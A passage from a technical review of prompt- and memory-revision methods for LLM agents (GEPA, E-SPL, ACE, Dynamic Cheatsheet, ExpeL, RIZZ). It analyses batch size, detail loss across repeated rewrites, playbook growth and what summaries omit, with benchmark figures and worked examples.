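These tests also used systems that were short, fixed sequences of model calls with a context window of 16,384 tokens, so a model can easily read three of their traces. The experiment doesn't show how well the same loop would work for agents whose traces run to hundreds of steps, for which designers most need summaries.

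### Contrasting successes with failures

GEPA's minibatch contains different tasks, so a failure on one and a success on another may only mean that the first task was harder. A system can remove this difference in difficulty by attempting the same task several times. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) uses this approach in a system called E-SPL, which trains the model's weights and revises its system prompt at the same time, using the same attempts.

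In each round, E-SPL tries three system prompts on ten problems, making five attempts at each problem with each prompt. It revises the prompt that did best, reflecting only on problems where some but not all of that prompt's attempts succeeded.

A model then summarises each attempt separately. Given the correct answer and the outcome, it records the attempt's reasoning steps, the principles it used from the system prompt, and the places where it went wrong or took a detour. Another call reads all five summaries, labelled as successes or failures, and proposes at most two edits for that problem, each adding a principle or changing an existing one. A final call combines the proposals from the whole batch, merges overlapping principles, and tries to keep each one to 32 words or fewer.

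Suppose the refund agent attempts its March report five times and gets the total right twice. Four of the five traces contain a warning about an outdated library, and both successful attempts requested the second page of results. A summary of one failed attempt might attribute the failure to the warning. Comparing all five attempts makes that unlikely, because at least one successful attempt had the same warning. The comparison suggests instead that requesting the second page made the difference. This is still a correlation across five attempts, and the successful ones may have had something else in common. Rerunning a failed attempt with only the suspected step changed would be a stronger test.

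The filter excludes problems that the prompt always solves, where there seems to be nothing to fix, and problems that it never solves, where there is no success for comparison. If the true success rate on a problem is q, the chance that five independent attempts include both outcomes is

1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵

This comes to 94% when q is 0.5, 41% when q is 0.1 or 0.9, and 10% when q is 0.02 or 0.98. E-SPL therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. It usually misses an occasional failure on an easy problem, and it ignores a mistake that the agent makes every time. If no instruction mentions further pages and the agent never opens them, every attempt at the March report fails and the filter drops that task, even though one line in the prompt might fix the mistake.

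E-SPL partly remedies this. In about a fifth of rounds, it compares the three prompts and tries to transfer useful principles from the other two into the best one. A problem that the best prompt always fails can still contribute a lesson if one of the other two solves it.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 and no weight training, evolving the prompts raised accuracy from 39.3% to 48.6% on HMMT, a mathematics competition, and from 36.5% to 40.0% on BeyondAIME, a harder set. The full system, with weight training, reached 52.7% and 45.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without the filter or with failures alone, so these gains don't show how much the contrast contributed.

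Some of the learned principles were also false. One gave a formula as exact for the largest number that divides every value of a certain kind of polynomial, but in general the formula is only a lower bound.

### Choosing which episodes to learn from

GEPA revises a prompt after only three examples, so the choice of examples affects what it can learn. By default, it shuffles the feedback set and works through it in order, regardless of the parent prompt's weaknesses. AdaGEPA keeps the first two examples and may replace the third with one that targets a weakness. It identifies the weakness from scores GEPA has already saved, so the choice needs no extra model calls.

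One test used Schema-Guided Dialogue, in which a system must track what a user wants from services such as restaurant booking. If the system often mistakes the user's intent when using the parent prompt, AdaGEPA looks for an example that tests intent recognition. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini for the task and GPT-5.1 for the revisions. They measured how often the system got every detail of the user's request right on services not used in the search.

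| Study | GEPA, half budget | AdaGEPA, half budget | GEPA, full budget | AdaGEPA, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (5 pairs of runs) | 28.1% | 34.0% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Second study (5 pairs) | 27.0% | 32.7% | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| Replication (10 pairs) | 27.9% | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.9% |

In the replication, the early advantage shrank, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +6.7 points, and the advantage at full budget disappeared. In the main experiments on five other benchmarks, AdaGEPA finished between 0.7 and 3.0 points ahead on validation tasks, with five pairs of runs on each benchmark. The most plausible benefit is speed, since targeted selection can bring up a useful example before the shuffled order reaches it. This fits a related experiment on LiveBench-Math, where a different targeted method led by 0.8 correct answers out of 50 midway through the search and by 0.5 at the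 end, when the default order had covered 99% of the feedback set.

Replacing more of the minibatch didn't help. On the dialogue task, a version that chose all three examples for difficulty and coverage led at first, then stalled at 54.0% on a combined validation score, while ordinary GEPA reached 56.3%. Replacing the third example at random was no better than the default. The two examples that stay in place probably keep the revision from overcorrecting for one weakness.

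AdaGEPA also costs money to prepare on this task, because it ranks possible replacements with a small statistical model fitted to the results of five or ten ordinary GEPA searches. Five searches cost $9.82, while a single run costs about $2. In a direct comparison on the unfamiliar services, the best prompt from those five searches scored 36.5% with no further work, while AdaGEPA's half-budget prompts averaged 32.7%. The comparison favors the GEPA prompt because it was picked as the best of five, and the interval around the difference is wide. Still, a designer who has already paid for the searches should test the best prompt from them first.

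### Rare failures and their frequencies

A larger batch is more likely to include a rare problem. If a failure affects 2% of tasks, a minibatch of three will contain an example about 6% of the time, and a batch of 40 will contain one about 55% of the time. But the revising model must then pick out one unusual report among 40 and give the problem space in the prompt.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Combee* that models often fail to do this. They studied ACE, which stores lessons as entries in a playbook that the agent reads before each task. When they increased the number of reflections per update from 1 to 100 on Formula, a set of numerical questions about company filings, the playbook shrank from 264 entries to 21 and accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.5%. All the reflections fitted within the model's context window, so truncation can't explain the loss.

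The missing entries included the most useful ones. ACE records how often each entry helps on a task. With single updates, 19 entries had helped at least three times, but with batches of 100, none had. Generic reminders had replaced specific lessons, such as how to round the result of a particular formula.

However, very small batches weren't always best. In this table, each AppWorld score is the average of the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios completed. A dash means the study has no result for that batch size.

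| Reflections per update | AppWorld score | Playbook tokens | Terminal-Bench 2.0 score | Playbook tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 53.3% | – | 32.2% | – |
| 1 | 58.1% | 1,578 | 37.9% | 9,067 |
| 5 | 63.7% | 4,697 | 29.9% | 4,983 |
| 10 | 65.4% | 2,329 | 33.3% | 3,967 |
| 20 | 58.1% | 954 | – | – |
| 30 | – | – | 31.0% | 3,150 |
| 40 | 55.7% | 526 | – | – |

On AppWorld, ten reflections per update worked better than one, perhaps because they showed which problems recurred. On Terminal-Bench, one reflection per update worked best, but the test covered only 29 tasks with three runs each, and the best and worst batch sizes differed by seven runs out of 87.

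A larger batch also means fewer edits from the same number of episodes, so these experiments change both batch size and the number of edits. *SEAGym* (2026), a study of harness revision, has the same problem. It divided 400 attempts in several ways, from 40 updates of ten attempts each to five updates of 80, and the results didn't rise or fall steadily with batch size. The saved updates show problems with both small and large batches. One update from a smaller batch changed the harness substantially because of a single real task failure. With batches of 80, each update had to cover 80 dissimilar traces with roughly the same budget of three to four million tokens. In the last batch of a run with 40 attempts per update, all 40 failed with the same configuration error, and the revision was mostly devoted to getting the agent to run again.

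Combee divides a batch of n reflections into about √n groups, has a model extract lessons from each group, and then combines the results. It also puts two copies of every reflection into the shuffled batch, so that a lesson missed in one copy can still be extracted from the other. With 40 reflections per update, this raised the AppWorld score from 55.7% to 65.8% and produced a playbook of 6,887 tokens.

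Keeping the reflections intact seems to matter as much as grouping them. Li and colleagues also tried summarising each reflection and then condensing those summaries before the update. With ACE on Formula, this version scored 72.5%, compared with 85.5% for Combee. A reflection is already a summary of an episode, so the extra rounds of summarising probably removed details that the reflections had preserved.

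Batching can also hide how often a failure occurs. "The agent sometimes reads only the first page" could describe 1 episode out of 40 or 20 out of 40. A rare failure may not justify a new instruction, since each one takes up space and may distract the agent on other tasks. Small batches can make a rare failure look common, because one failure in a minibatch of three looks like a problem with a third of all tasks. Ordinary code could keep a count beside each merged lesson, but accurate counts depend on recognising when two differently worded diagnoses describe the same failure.

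### Tasks that need opposite advice

Two correct lessons can conflict. Suppose one client wants refund totals in dollars and another wants each currency listed separately. A revising model that merges the two complaints may write "take care with currencies", which helps neither client. A better edit would state the condition under which each rule applies. E-SPL includes an explicit request for such conditions, and many of its principles take the form "for problems of this type, do this". But the model can write a condition only if the summaries include the detail that distinguishes the cases, here the client's name.

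Chen and colleagues saw something like this conflict when they replaced the whole minibatch on the dialogue task. The resulting prompts scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary GEPA's on identifying the user's intent, but 4.9 points lower on recognising what information the user had asked for. The share of examples with every detail right was 3.1 points lower.

GEPA's Pareto set can hold prompts with opposite advice throughout the search, because each may be the best on some task. But at the end, GEPA returns only the prompt with the best average score. If no revision has combined the two pieces of advice by then, the returned prompt omits the one that suits fewer tasks.

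A revised prompt can score higher on average even if it contains a false rule. In the logic puzzles that Melcer and colleagues used, the solver works out who is telling the truth, and the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". In one run, a model acting as critic wrongly claimed that a puzzle had a definite solution. The revised prompt then stated that these puzzles always have definite answers and that the solver should never accept "unknown" too early. The false rule raised accuracy because the solver had been giving up on many puzzles it could solve. When the feedback contained the correct answers, the revisions usually gave milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The solver often followed that advice only partly, gave up early, and scored lower.

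## Rewriting the lessons round after round

An agent in regular use goes through many revisions. After each one, the new prompt becomes the starting point for the next:

pₜ₊₁ = U(pₜ, Sₜ)

The summary Sₜ covers only the latest episodes, so earlier lessons must reach the next round through the prompt pₜ. If the revising model leaves out a lesson once, the agent may have to fail again to relearn it. A false rule in pₜ also carries over, and every later rewrite builds on it.

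### Notes rewritten as a whole

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) has a model keep notes while it works through a series of problems. The model answers each problem with the notes in its prompt. Another call, the curator, then reads the old notes, the problem and the model's answer, and rewrites the notes in full. The curator has to judge whether a solution is worth saving without seeing the correct answer.

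The method works very well when one trick solves every problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with the cheatsheet instructions but no notes, and 93% with notes. Early in the series, it had written and saved a Python program that tries every combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%.

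Suzgun and colleagues also noticed that the curator sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying its old notes into the new version. Because the new version replaces the old one, those notes were lost.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, named two ways in which revised prompts lose detail. One is brevity bias, the tendency of repeated revision to drift towards short, generic instructions. They cite a study of software testing in which revision kept producing near-identical lines such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which would suit almost any project. They also criticise GEPA for favouring brevity, even though it includes an instruction to keep niche facts.

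Context collapse is more sudden. A model rewriting a long set of notes returns a much shorter one, losing most of the detail in a single step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the notes contained 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

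That rewrite deleted more than 99% of the text. The long notes had added only three points, so losing them can't explain the whole 9.6-point drop. Either the short notes themselves did harm or the scores are noisy, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

### How long a detail survives

Notes can also erode without a collapse. Suppose that each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 0.95, independently of the other rewrites. The chance that the detail survives 20 rewrites is

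0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A curator that loses 5% of the remaining details at each rewrite will lose nearly two thirds of them over 20 rounds. To give each detail a 90% chance of surviving that long, it would have to keep about 99.5% of them at every rewrite.

Real rewrites aren't independent in this way, partly because some details are more durable than others. A detail that has survived ten rewrites is probably one that the model tends to keep. If half the details always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.9, the first rewrite still keeps 95% on average, but 56% remain after 20 rounds, compared with 36% if every detail survived each rewrite with probability 0.95. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that after a model compacted long conversations three times, 62.0% of general knowledge survived, but only 36.3% of corrections to procedures and 31.5% of facts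 about particular events. Lessons for an agent are mostly corrections to procedures, so they may be among the less durable details.

Details also tend to disappear together. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent saw ten facts once, in a file that the experimenters then deleted. Of the later summaries, 106 contained none of the facts and two contained all ten. Those two came after the agent accidentally retrieved the facts in a search, and the next summary omitted them. With grouped losses like these, the average number of surviving details can match the formula even though each summary usually keeps all of them or none.

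The formula also leaves out relearning, and it assumes that the original is unavailable. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) had a model collect twelve facts from a long document while repeatedly condensing its notes. The model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts when its summaries overwrote the earlier text, and about 95% when it could retrieve the originals. These experiments all concern compaction rather than lessons from separate episodes, but in both cases a model rewrites text that it has already rewritten.

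A rewrite can also keep a lesson but change its meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that language models distort how certain a statement sounds when they rewrite it, and that the distortion grows in some chains of rewrites. For example, "The total may be wrong because the agent read only the first page" could become "The total was wrong because the agent read only the first page", and the next model would have no reason to doubt it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that stricter instructions and a lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness, reduce the distortion of information in general. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that lowering the temperature did not fix the distortion of certainty.

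### Lists that a model edits

A designer can avoid full rewrites by storing the lessons as a list and letting the model change one item at a time. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) did this before Dynamic Cheatsheet. Its agent collects episodes on training tasks, and a model then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for good habits across several successes. The model can add a rule, edit one, vote for one or vote against one. Each rule starts with a count of two. An edit or a vote for the rule raises the count by one, a vote against lowers it by one, and the system deletes the rule when its count reaches zero.

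With GPT-3.5 as the agent and GPT-4 as the editor of the rules, ExpeL raised success from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld. Some of the gain came from successful traces included in the agent's prompt. With rules alone, the agent reached 36% on HotpotQA and 50% on ALFWorld. Giving the editor Reflexion-style reflections as well as the traces lowered the HotpotQA result from 39% to 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that false statements in the reflections misled the editor.

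ACE, the playbook method that Combee tested with large batches, combines a list with Dynamic Cheatsheet's habit of learning after every task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues divide the work among three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and points out which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trace, along with the correct answer or test results if there are any, and extracts lessons. It can refine them over several rounds, up to five in the main experiments.
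3. The curator turns the lessons into a few short entries. It doesn't write out the existing playbook again.
4. Ordinary code adds the entries. Each has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counts of how often it helped or harmed.
5. Code compares the entries by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, and removes near-duplicates. It can do this after every update or wait until the playbook becomes too long.

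If the refund agent's playbook already has a rule about requesting further pages, and the agent then fails because it added euros to dollars, the curator adds one entry about currencies. The rule about pages keeps its exact wording because no model had to reproduce it.

The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles, so a stronger model couldn't pass its knowledge to a weaker one. In this table, the AppWorld score is the average of the task and scenario completion rates on a normal and a harder test set. The finance score is the average of the scores on Formula and FiNER, a test of labelling figures in company filings.

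| Method | When it learned | Correct answers during learning | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | – | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| GEPA | Before the test | Yes | 46.4% | 72.5% |
| ACE | Before the test | Yes | 59.4% | 81.9% |
| ACE | Before the test | No | 57.2% | 77.1% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | During the test | No | 51.9% | 65.4% |
| ACE | During the test | No | 56.1% | 72.9% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compare Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9% with a higher figure for ACE, 59.5%, but in that run ACE started with a playbook from the training tasks. The fairer lead is about four points. (Lee and colleagues later reported a higher score than ACE's on text classification for Meta-Harness, whose revising model reads full traces.)

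AppWorld gives the reflector useful feedback even without correct answers, because code either runs or fails. FiNER gives it much less. When ACE learned during the FiNER test without correct answers, it scored 67.3%, below the 70.7% the model scored with no notes.

A further experiment compared ACE's usual small additions with a version that rewrote the playbook in full. On the normal AppWorld tasks, the agent completed 63.7% with no notes, 67.3% with full rewrites and 76.2% with small additions. For scenarios, the figures were 42.9%, 46.4% and 64.3%. Most of ACE's gain therefore came from leaving old entries alone. Removing both the reflector and the repeated passes over the training tasks had a smaller effect, lowering the four-part AppWorld average from 59.4% to 55.1%.

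Long playbooks cost more to use. ACE's agent read about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, more than twice as many as GEPA's, although discounts for repeated text can reduce the cost considerably.

### What rewriting damages

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tried to find out which part of an update causes the harm. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids. GPT-5.4 built its notes from correct solutions, one at a time, so bad source material couldn't explain the harm. The versions of the experiment differed in what the model could do to the old notes.

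| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Keep no notes | 38.6% |
| Rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Add entries only, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, with no summarising | 76.6% |

The first gap between versions with notes is uncertain because the rewriting version's results varied by about seven points between runs. The larger gaps suggest that deleting entries is safer than rewording them, and that old entries can bias new ones. If an early entry describes a puzzle wrongly, the model may wrongly apply the same description to later puzzles. Hiding the old entries is impractical because the model then can't avoid duplicating them, and with eight puzzles per update the notes eventually outgrew its context window.

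In one experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without notes, then repeatedly updated notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. After ten rounds, it solved only ten of them. The test used only puzzles the model had just solved, and some of those successes were lucky, so the starting point looks better than it was. A larger test avoids much of this problem. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, accuracy still fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updating notes from correct answers.

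Processing all 19 solutions at once did less harm than processing them one by one, with average accuracy of 70.0% against 55.8% over ten runs. A designer could therefore occasionally rebuild the notes from the original episodes instead of always revising the last version. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle within a single session. Each compaction works only on original text and discards the previous compacted version. With Kimi K2.6 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, this method completed 61.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, against 55.5% for ordinary summaries. The method also shortens text by deleting parts of it rather than paraphrasing, so both choices may have contributed. It drops old material by design, whereas a prompt full of lessons needs to keep it.

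### Votes for a wrong rule

Votes and counts are supposed to remove bad entries from a list, but they can also protect them. Suppose the refund agent's first clients all trade in dollars, and ExpeL's editor adds the rule "refund amounts are in dollars, so add them directly". Most later clients also trade in dollars, so three votes in four favour the rule. If the votes are independent, the chance that a rule with count k ever reaches zero is

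((1 − a) / a)ᵏ

where a is the share of votes in favour and is above one half. The new rule has a count of two, so its chance of deletion is (1/3)², or 11%. If its count first climbs to five, the chance falls to 0.4%. The agent may go on mishandling every client who trades in euros. Even an attempt to soften the wording raises the count, because an edit counts as support.

In ACE, the counts can also influence which entries the agent uses. The version of ACE's prompt in *AgentStream* (2026) shows the agent how often each entry helped or harmed, and includes the instruction "Prefer high-helpful, low-harmful bullets." An entry with a good record therefore gets used more, appears in more successful episodes and can earn more credit, even if the agent would have succeeded without it.

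ACE can tolerate a fair amount of bad advice when it also receives good feedback. Zhang, Hu and colleagues told the reflector to produce harmful lessons at fixed intervals while ACE learned FiNER. With one harmful reflection every five steps, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%. It dropped below the no-notes score only when every reflection was harmful, falling to 66.7%. But deliberately bad advice may be easier to notice than a rule that works for most clients but fails for some.

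### Playbooks that only grow

Small additions prevent a sudden collapse, but they can let the playbook grow too large. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an ACE agent on FiNER. The agent's curator could add entries but never change or delete them. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps. By step 1,000, the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, and accuracy was 6.85%. In 71.8% of the final validation samples, the agent gave no answer that the grader could extract.

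*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) tested long playbooks on several benchmarks. On AppWorld with detailed test feedback, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 with no playbook and 46.6 with the whole one. Randomised experiments then identified the blocks that helped, and with only those the model scored 84.9 while reading 31% of the text. The playbook did contain useful lessons, but the rest of it did more harm than they did good. On ALFWorld, however, a whole playbook raised the same model's score from 74.9 to 83.6.

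*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* describes ACE as never removing a lesson, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a step that prunes old or unhelpful entries. Their results on FiNER barely changed when they set the maximum playbook length between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *RIZZ*. They found that the released code sets the size limit only through a sentence in the curator's prompt, and that the playbook grew past 130,000 tokens when the limit was 80,000.

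### Separate playbooks for different tasks

A single playbook can also cause interference, in which a lesson from one kind of task hurts performance on another. "Request every page before you answer" helps an agent compute a monthly total, but it wastes steps when the agent needs the latest refund and the newest record is at the top of the first page. Rewriting makes interference worse because it tends to remove the conditions that limit a rule. In ALFWorld, Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw interference between two similar chores, moving an object and cleaning an object before moving it. Lessons from one misled the agent on the other. Over a sequence of 15 simulated science tasks, overgeneralised entries built up about five times as fast in notes the model revised jointly across tasks as in notes it wrote afresh for each task.

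Suzgun and colleagues suggested separate notes for separate subjects, and RIZZ creates them automatically. A model gives each query a two-part label, such as "complete-code-snippet/numpy-array" for a question about a Python library. RIZZ then looks for a branch with the same or a very similar label, and opens a new one if it finds none. Each branch stores successful examples, if-then rules and mistakes. RIZZ saves an example only if an automatic verifier gives the answer a high enough score.

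Branches with the same first part form a family. A rule starts in one branch and can move up to the family's playbook, and then to a global one, if it proves useful more widely. The agent can also retrieve good examples and rules from other branches. Only mistakes stay within their own branch, so that a warning about one task doesn't become a ban on another.

Goel and colleagues tested RIZZ with Claude Haiku 4.5. These are average scores out of 100:

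| Benchmark | No memory | ACE | RIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE (eight kinds of task in sequence) | 63.7 | 4.7 | 70.6 |
| StreamBench (three kinds of task, interleaved) | 60.1 | 17.2 | 63.4 |
| LongMemEval-S (questions about past conversations) | 20.2 | 8.2 | 48.4 |
| τ-Bench (customer service with tools) | 35.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

ACE's very low scores mostly reflect technical faults. Its playbook outgrew the model's context window, so many requests returned an error. On the medical part of StreamBench, the grader treated the first number in each response as the diagnosis, but ACE's long responses often began with numbers from the patient's history. Goel and colleagues checked a sample and found that about 70% of ACE's diagnoses were right, though the grader had accepted only 9%. The τ-Bench comparison, in which RIZZ led ACE by three points, is more informative.

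Separate branches also seem to explain little of RIZZ's advantage. On 1,000 TRACE examples with GPT-4o mini, the full system scored 50.5 and a single-branch version scored 48.5. That two-point gap is small, since three runs of the full system on a similar sample differed by up to 1.5 points. Removing the stored rules and examples from the prompt lowered the score by 6.6 points.

Splitting the notes can even make them worse. On DS-1000, the programming part of StreamBench, RIZZ split the questions into roughly forty branches, most with fewer than ten examples, and scored 46.7, compared with 53.6 without memory. Goel and colleagues tried merging the small branches by programming library, but the score didn't recover.

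## What information a summary leaves out

A model can lose a lesson when it rewrites its notes. If the first summary of an episode omits the lesson, no later rewrite can recover it. Information theory makes this limit precise and also explains why a full trace isn't always more useful than a summary.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a revising model wants to identify C, the cause of a failure. Its uncertainty before it reads anything is the entropy H(C), measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(C; τ) is the average amount by which a perfect reader of the trace τ could reduce that uncertainty. If the summariser writes S from τ alone, then

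I(C; S) ≤ I(C; τ)

This is the data-processing inequality: processing a record can't add information about the cause. (The score counts as part of τ here.)

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves a matching result about guesses for agents that pass messages to each other. A reader with the full trace could write the same summary, apply any rule for guessing the cause from it, and be right just as often as a reader who has only the summary. The best guess from the trace is therefore at least as good as the best guess from the summary.

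The inequality does not apply if the summariser has sources other than the trace. In E-SPL, for example, the summariser also receives the correct answer, so its summaries can contain information that the trace lacks.

A bigger problem is that the inequality assumes a perfect reader, whereas language models can miss details in a long text, especially in the middle, as *GenericAgent* (2026) notes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, a reader could decrypt it and learn everything in the plain text. A real reader learns almost nothing until somebody decrypts it, so processing has made the message more useful. They measure this with a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

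I_V(τ → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | τ)

Here H_V(C) is the lowest average penalty for wrong predictions that any method in V can achieve without the text, and H_V(C | τ) is the lowest with the text. If V contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, a summary can contain more usable information than its trace. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any new information.

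Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion by treating a distracted model as one that reads a damaged copy of the text. The damaged copy may be no better than a good summary of the original. In their experiments on questions that require several facts, a single model generally did at least as well as teams that passed messages, except when it had only 100 tokens for reasoning. Reading for those questions is much easier than reading a trace with hundreds of steps.

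### A worked example

In this constructed example, a customer asks an agent to book a flight to San José, Costa Rica, on 4 March. The booking can fail for three reasons.

| Cause | Probability | Decisive line in the trace | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped date format | 1/2 | The agent types `03/04` and the website shows flights for 3 April | No seats available |
| Sold-out flight | 1/4 | The website shows no seats left on 4 March | No seats available |
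| Wrong airport code | 1/4 | The agent enters SJC, which is San Jose, California | No such route |

The uncertainty about the cause is

H(C) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

Suppose a summary contains only the last error. It can't distinguish a swapped date from a sold-out flight. Since each cause always produces the same error, the information in the summary equals the entropy of the error message, which is "No seats available" three quarters of the time:

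I(C; S) = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits

A reader who sees "No seats available" should guess a swapped date, which is right two times in three. "No such route" appears only when the airport code is wrong. The first message appears in three quarters of cases and the second in the rest, so the reader is right ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × 1 = 75% of the time.

The full trace contains all 1.5 bits, but the reader has to find the decisive line. Suppose it does so with probability q, whatever the cause, and otherwise guesses the commonest cause, a swapped date. It is then right with probability

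q + (1 − q) × ½ = 0.5 + 0.5q

This exceeds 75% only if q is greater than 0.5. A model that finds the line 30% of the time is right in 65% of cases, so it would do better with the summary.

At q = 0.5 both readers are right 75% of the time, but they make different mistakes. The reader of summaries blames the date format for every sold-out flight, however many episodes it sees. The reader of full traces misses the decisive line in half of the sold-out episodes. If its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding that line at least once in five such episodes. A revising model that works from many episodes may benefit from full traces even when it reads each one poorly, though the benefit is smaller if it tends to overlook the same kind of line.

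If the reader has both texts, always notices the last error and sometimes also finds the decisive line, it is right with probability 0.75 + 0.25q, which is at least as high as with the summary alone. This supports keeping the original traces beside the reports, as Agentic Harness Engineering does, as long as the extra text doesn't distract the model from the summary.

### Deciding what to keep in advance

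A summary that included the date of the search would have solved the problem in the example, but the summariser would have had to recognise that the date mattered before anyone asked about it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a summary as a prediction about what will matter later in the session. *KVMem* (2026) adds that a larger summary reduces the risk of a bad prediction but uses up the space that summarising was meant to save.

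In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) work out how short a summary can be if it must let a reader answer any question from a given set. They prove that this minimum equals the length of the shortest message that solves a standard problem from communication theory. In that problem, one person knows the data and sends a single message to another, who must use it to answer a question the sender hasn't seen.

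For some questions, the minimum is close to the length of the original. Suppose a project uses 200 software packages out of about a million, and someone may later ask whether it uses any particular one. A summary that always gives the right answer has to determine the whole list, which takes at least

200 × log₂(2²⁰ / 200) ≈ 2,470 bits

Writing out the packages' 20-bit identifiers takes 4,000 bits, so there is little to save.

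Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a set of 15,000 items. They told it that the only later questions would be whether an item was in the set. The answers were close to random guessing, and a control experiment showed that the compaction had caused the errors. The test is extreme because an arbitrary list has no gist to summarise. Most questions about a failed episode are easier to predict, but some arise only from comparison with other episodes. For example, if this week's failures share a library version, a revising model can check for the same pattern in last week's failures only when the summaries mention the version.

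### Six kinds of loss

The table classifies the details that a summary can lose, with constructed examples from the flight-booking agent.

| Loss | What happened | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings and values | The agent typed `03/04` | "The agent entered the travel date" |
| Order | The agent paid, then read the baggage rules | "The agent read the baggage rules and paid" |
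| Distant causes | The website misread the date at step 6, and the booking failed at step 40 | "The booking failed because no seats were available" |
| Actions not taken | The agent never searched nearby airports | "There were no other options" |
| Failure frequencies | The payment page timed out in 1 of 40 episodes | "The payment page sometimes times out" |
| Uncertainty | "The fare may include a bag" | "The fare includes a bag" |

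The published examples mostly come from compaction during an episode, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt revision.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries discard specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, because they favour general patterns. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a model that extracted the key information from mathematics problems occasionally dropped an instruction to answer in per cent, and the solver answered 0.05 instead of 5%. A revising model that saw only the extracted version could not explain the wrong answer. In *ACON* (2026), which presents a method for improving an agent's summaries, Kang, Chen and colleagues show a summary of a music app's functions that omitted `play_music`, even though the agent's task was to play an album.

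The order of steps matters to a diagnosis because a cause has to come before its effect. If the flight agent read the baggage rules only after it paid, it needs an instruction to read them before paying, but the summary in the table suggests that it already does. Distant causes are easy to leave out of a summary because the early step often looks routine.

Actions the agent didn't take are even harder to capture in a summary, because a trace records only what it did. In one ACON example, an agent on GPT-4.1 Mini had to delete some PDF files. It logged in and received an access token, but according to the summary there was "no visible method to use it in subsequent calls." The function for listing files accepted the token as a parameter. The agent had not yet found this method, but the summary described the problem as a limitation of the software. The agent recovered on its next call, but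 a model revising the prompt might have added the false claim.

Kang and colleagues also give three summaries from a task to find when the Dodgers last played the Yankees in the World Series. The answers are 1981, 1955 and 1956, all stated without doubt, though at most one can be right. The summaries probably come from separate runs, so the mistakes may have started in the searches, but a reader with only one summary would have no reason to check it.

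The same three summaries differ in how they report repeated failure. One describes the agent refining its searches "multiple times", while another records three failed searches, and only the count shows how persistent the problem was.

A mostly accurate summary can make these losses harder to notice. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if most of the information is right, the model acts as if it has everything and doesn't return to the original files. Some coding agents try to prevent this. Pi tells the model that a summary has replaced its earlier history. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI prompts the model to check a new summary for critical omissions. Such a check can catch a missing file path, but not a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

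### Evidence that never reaches the trace

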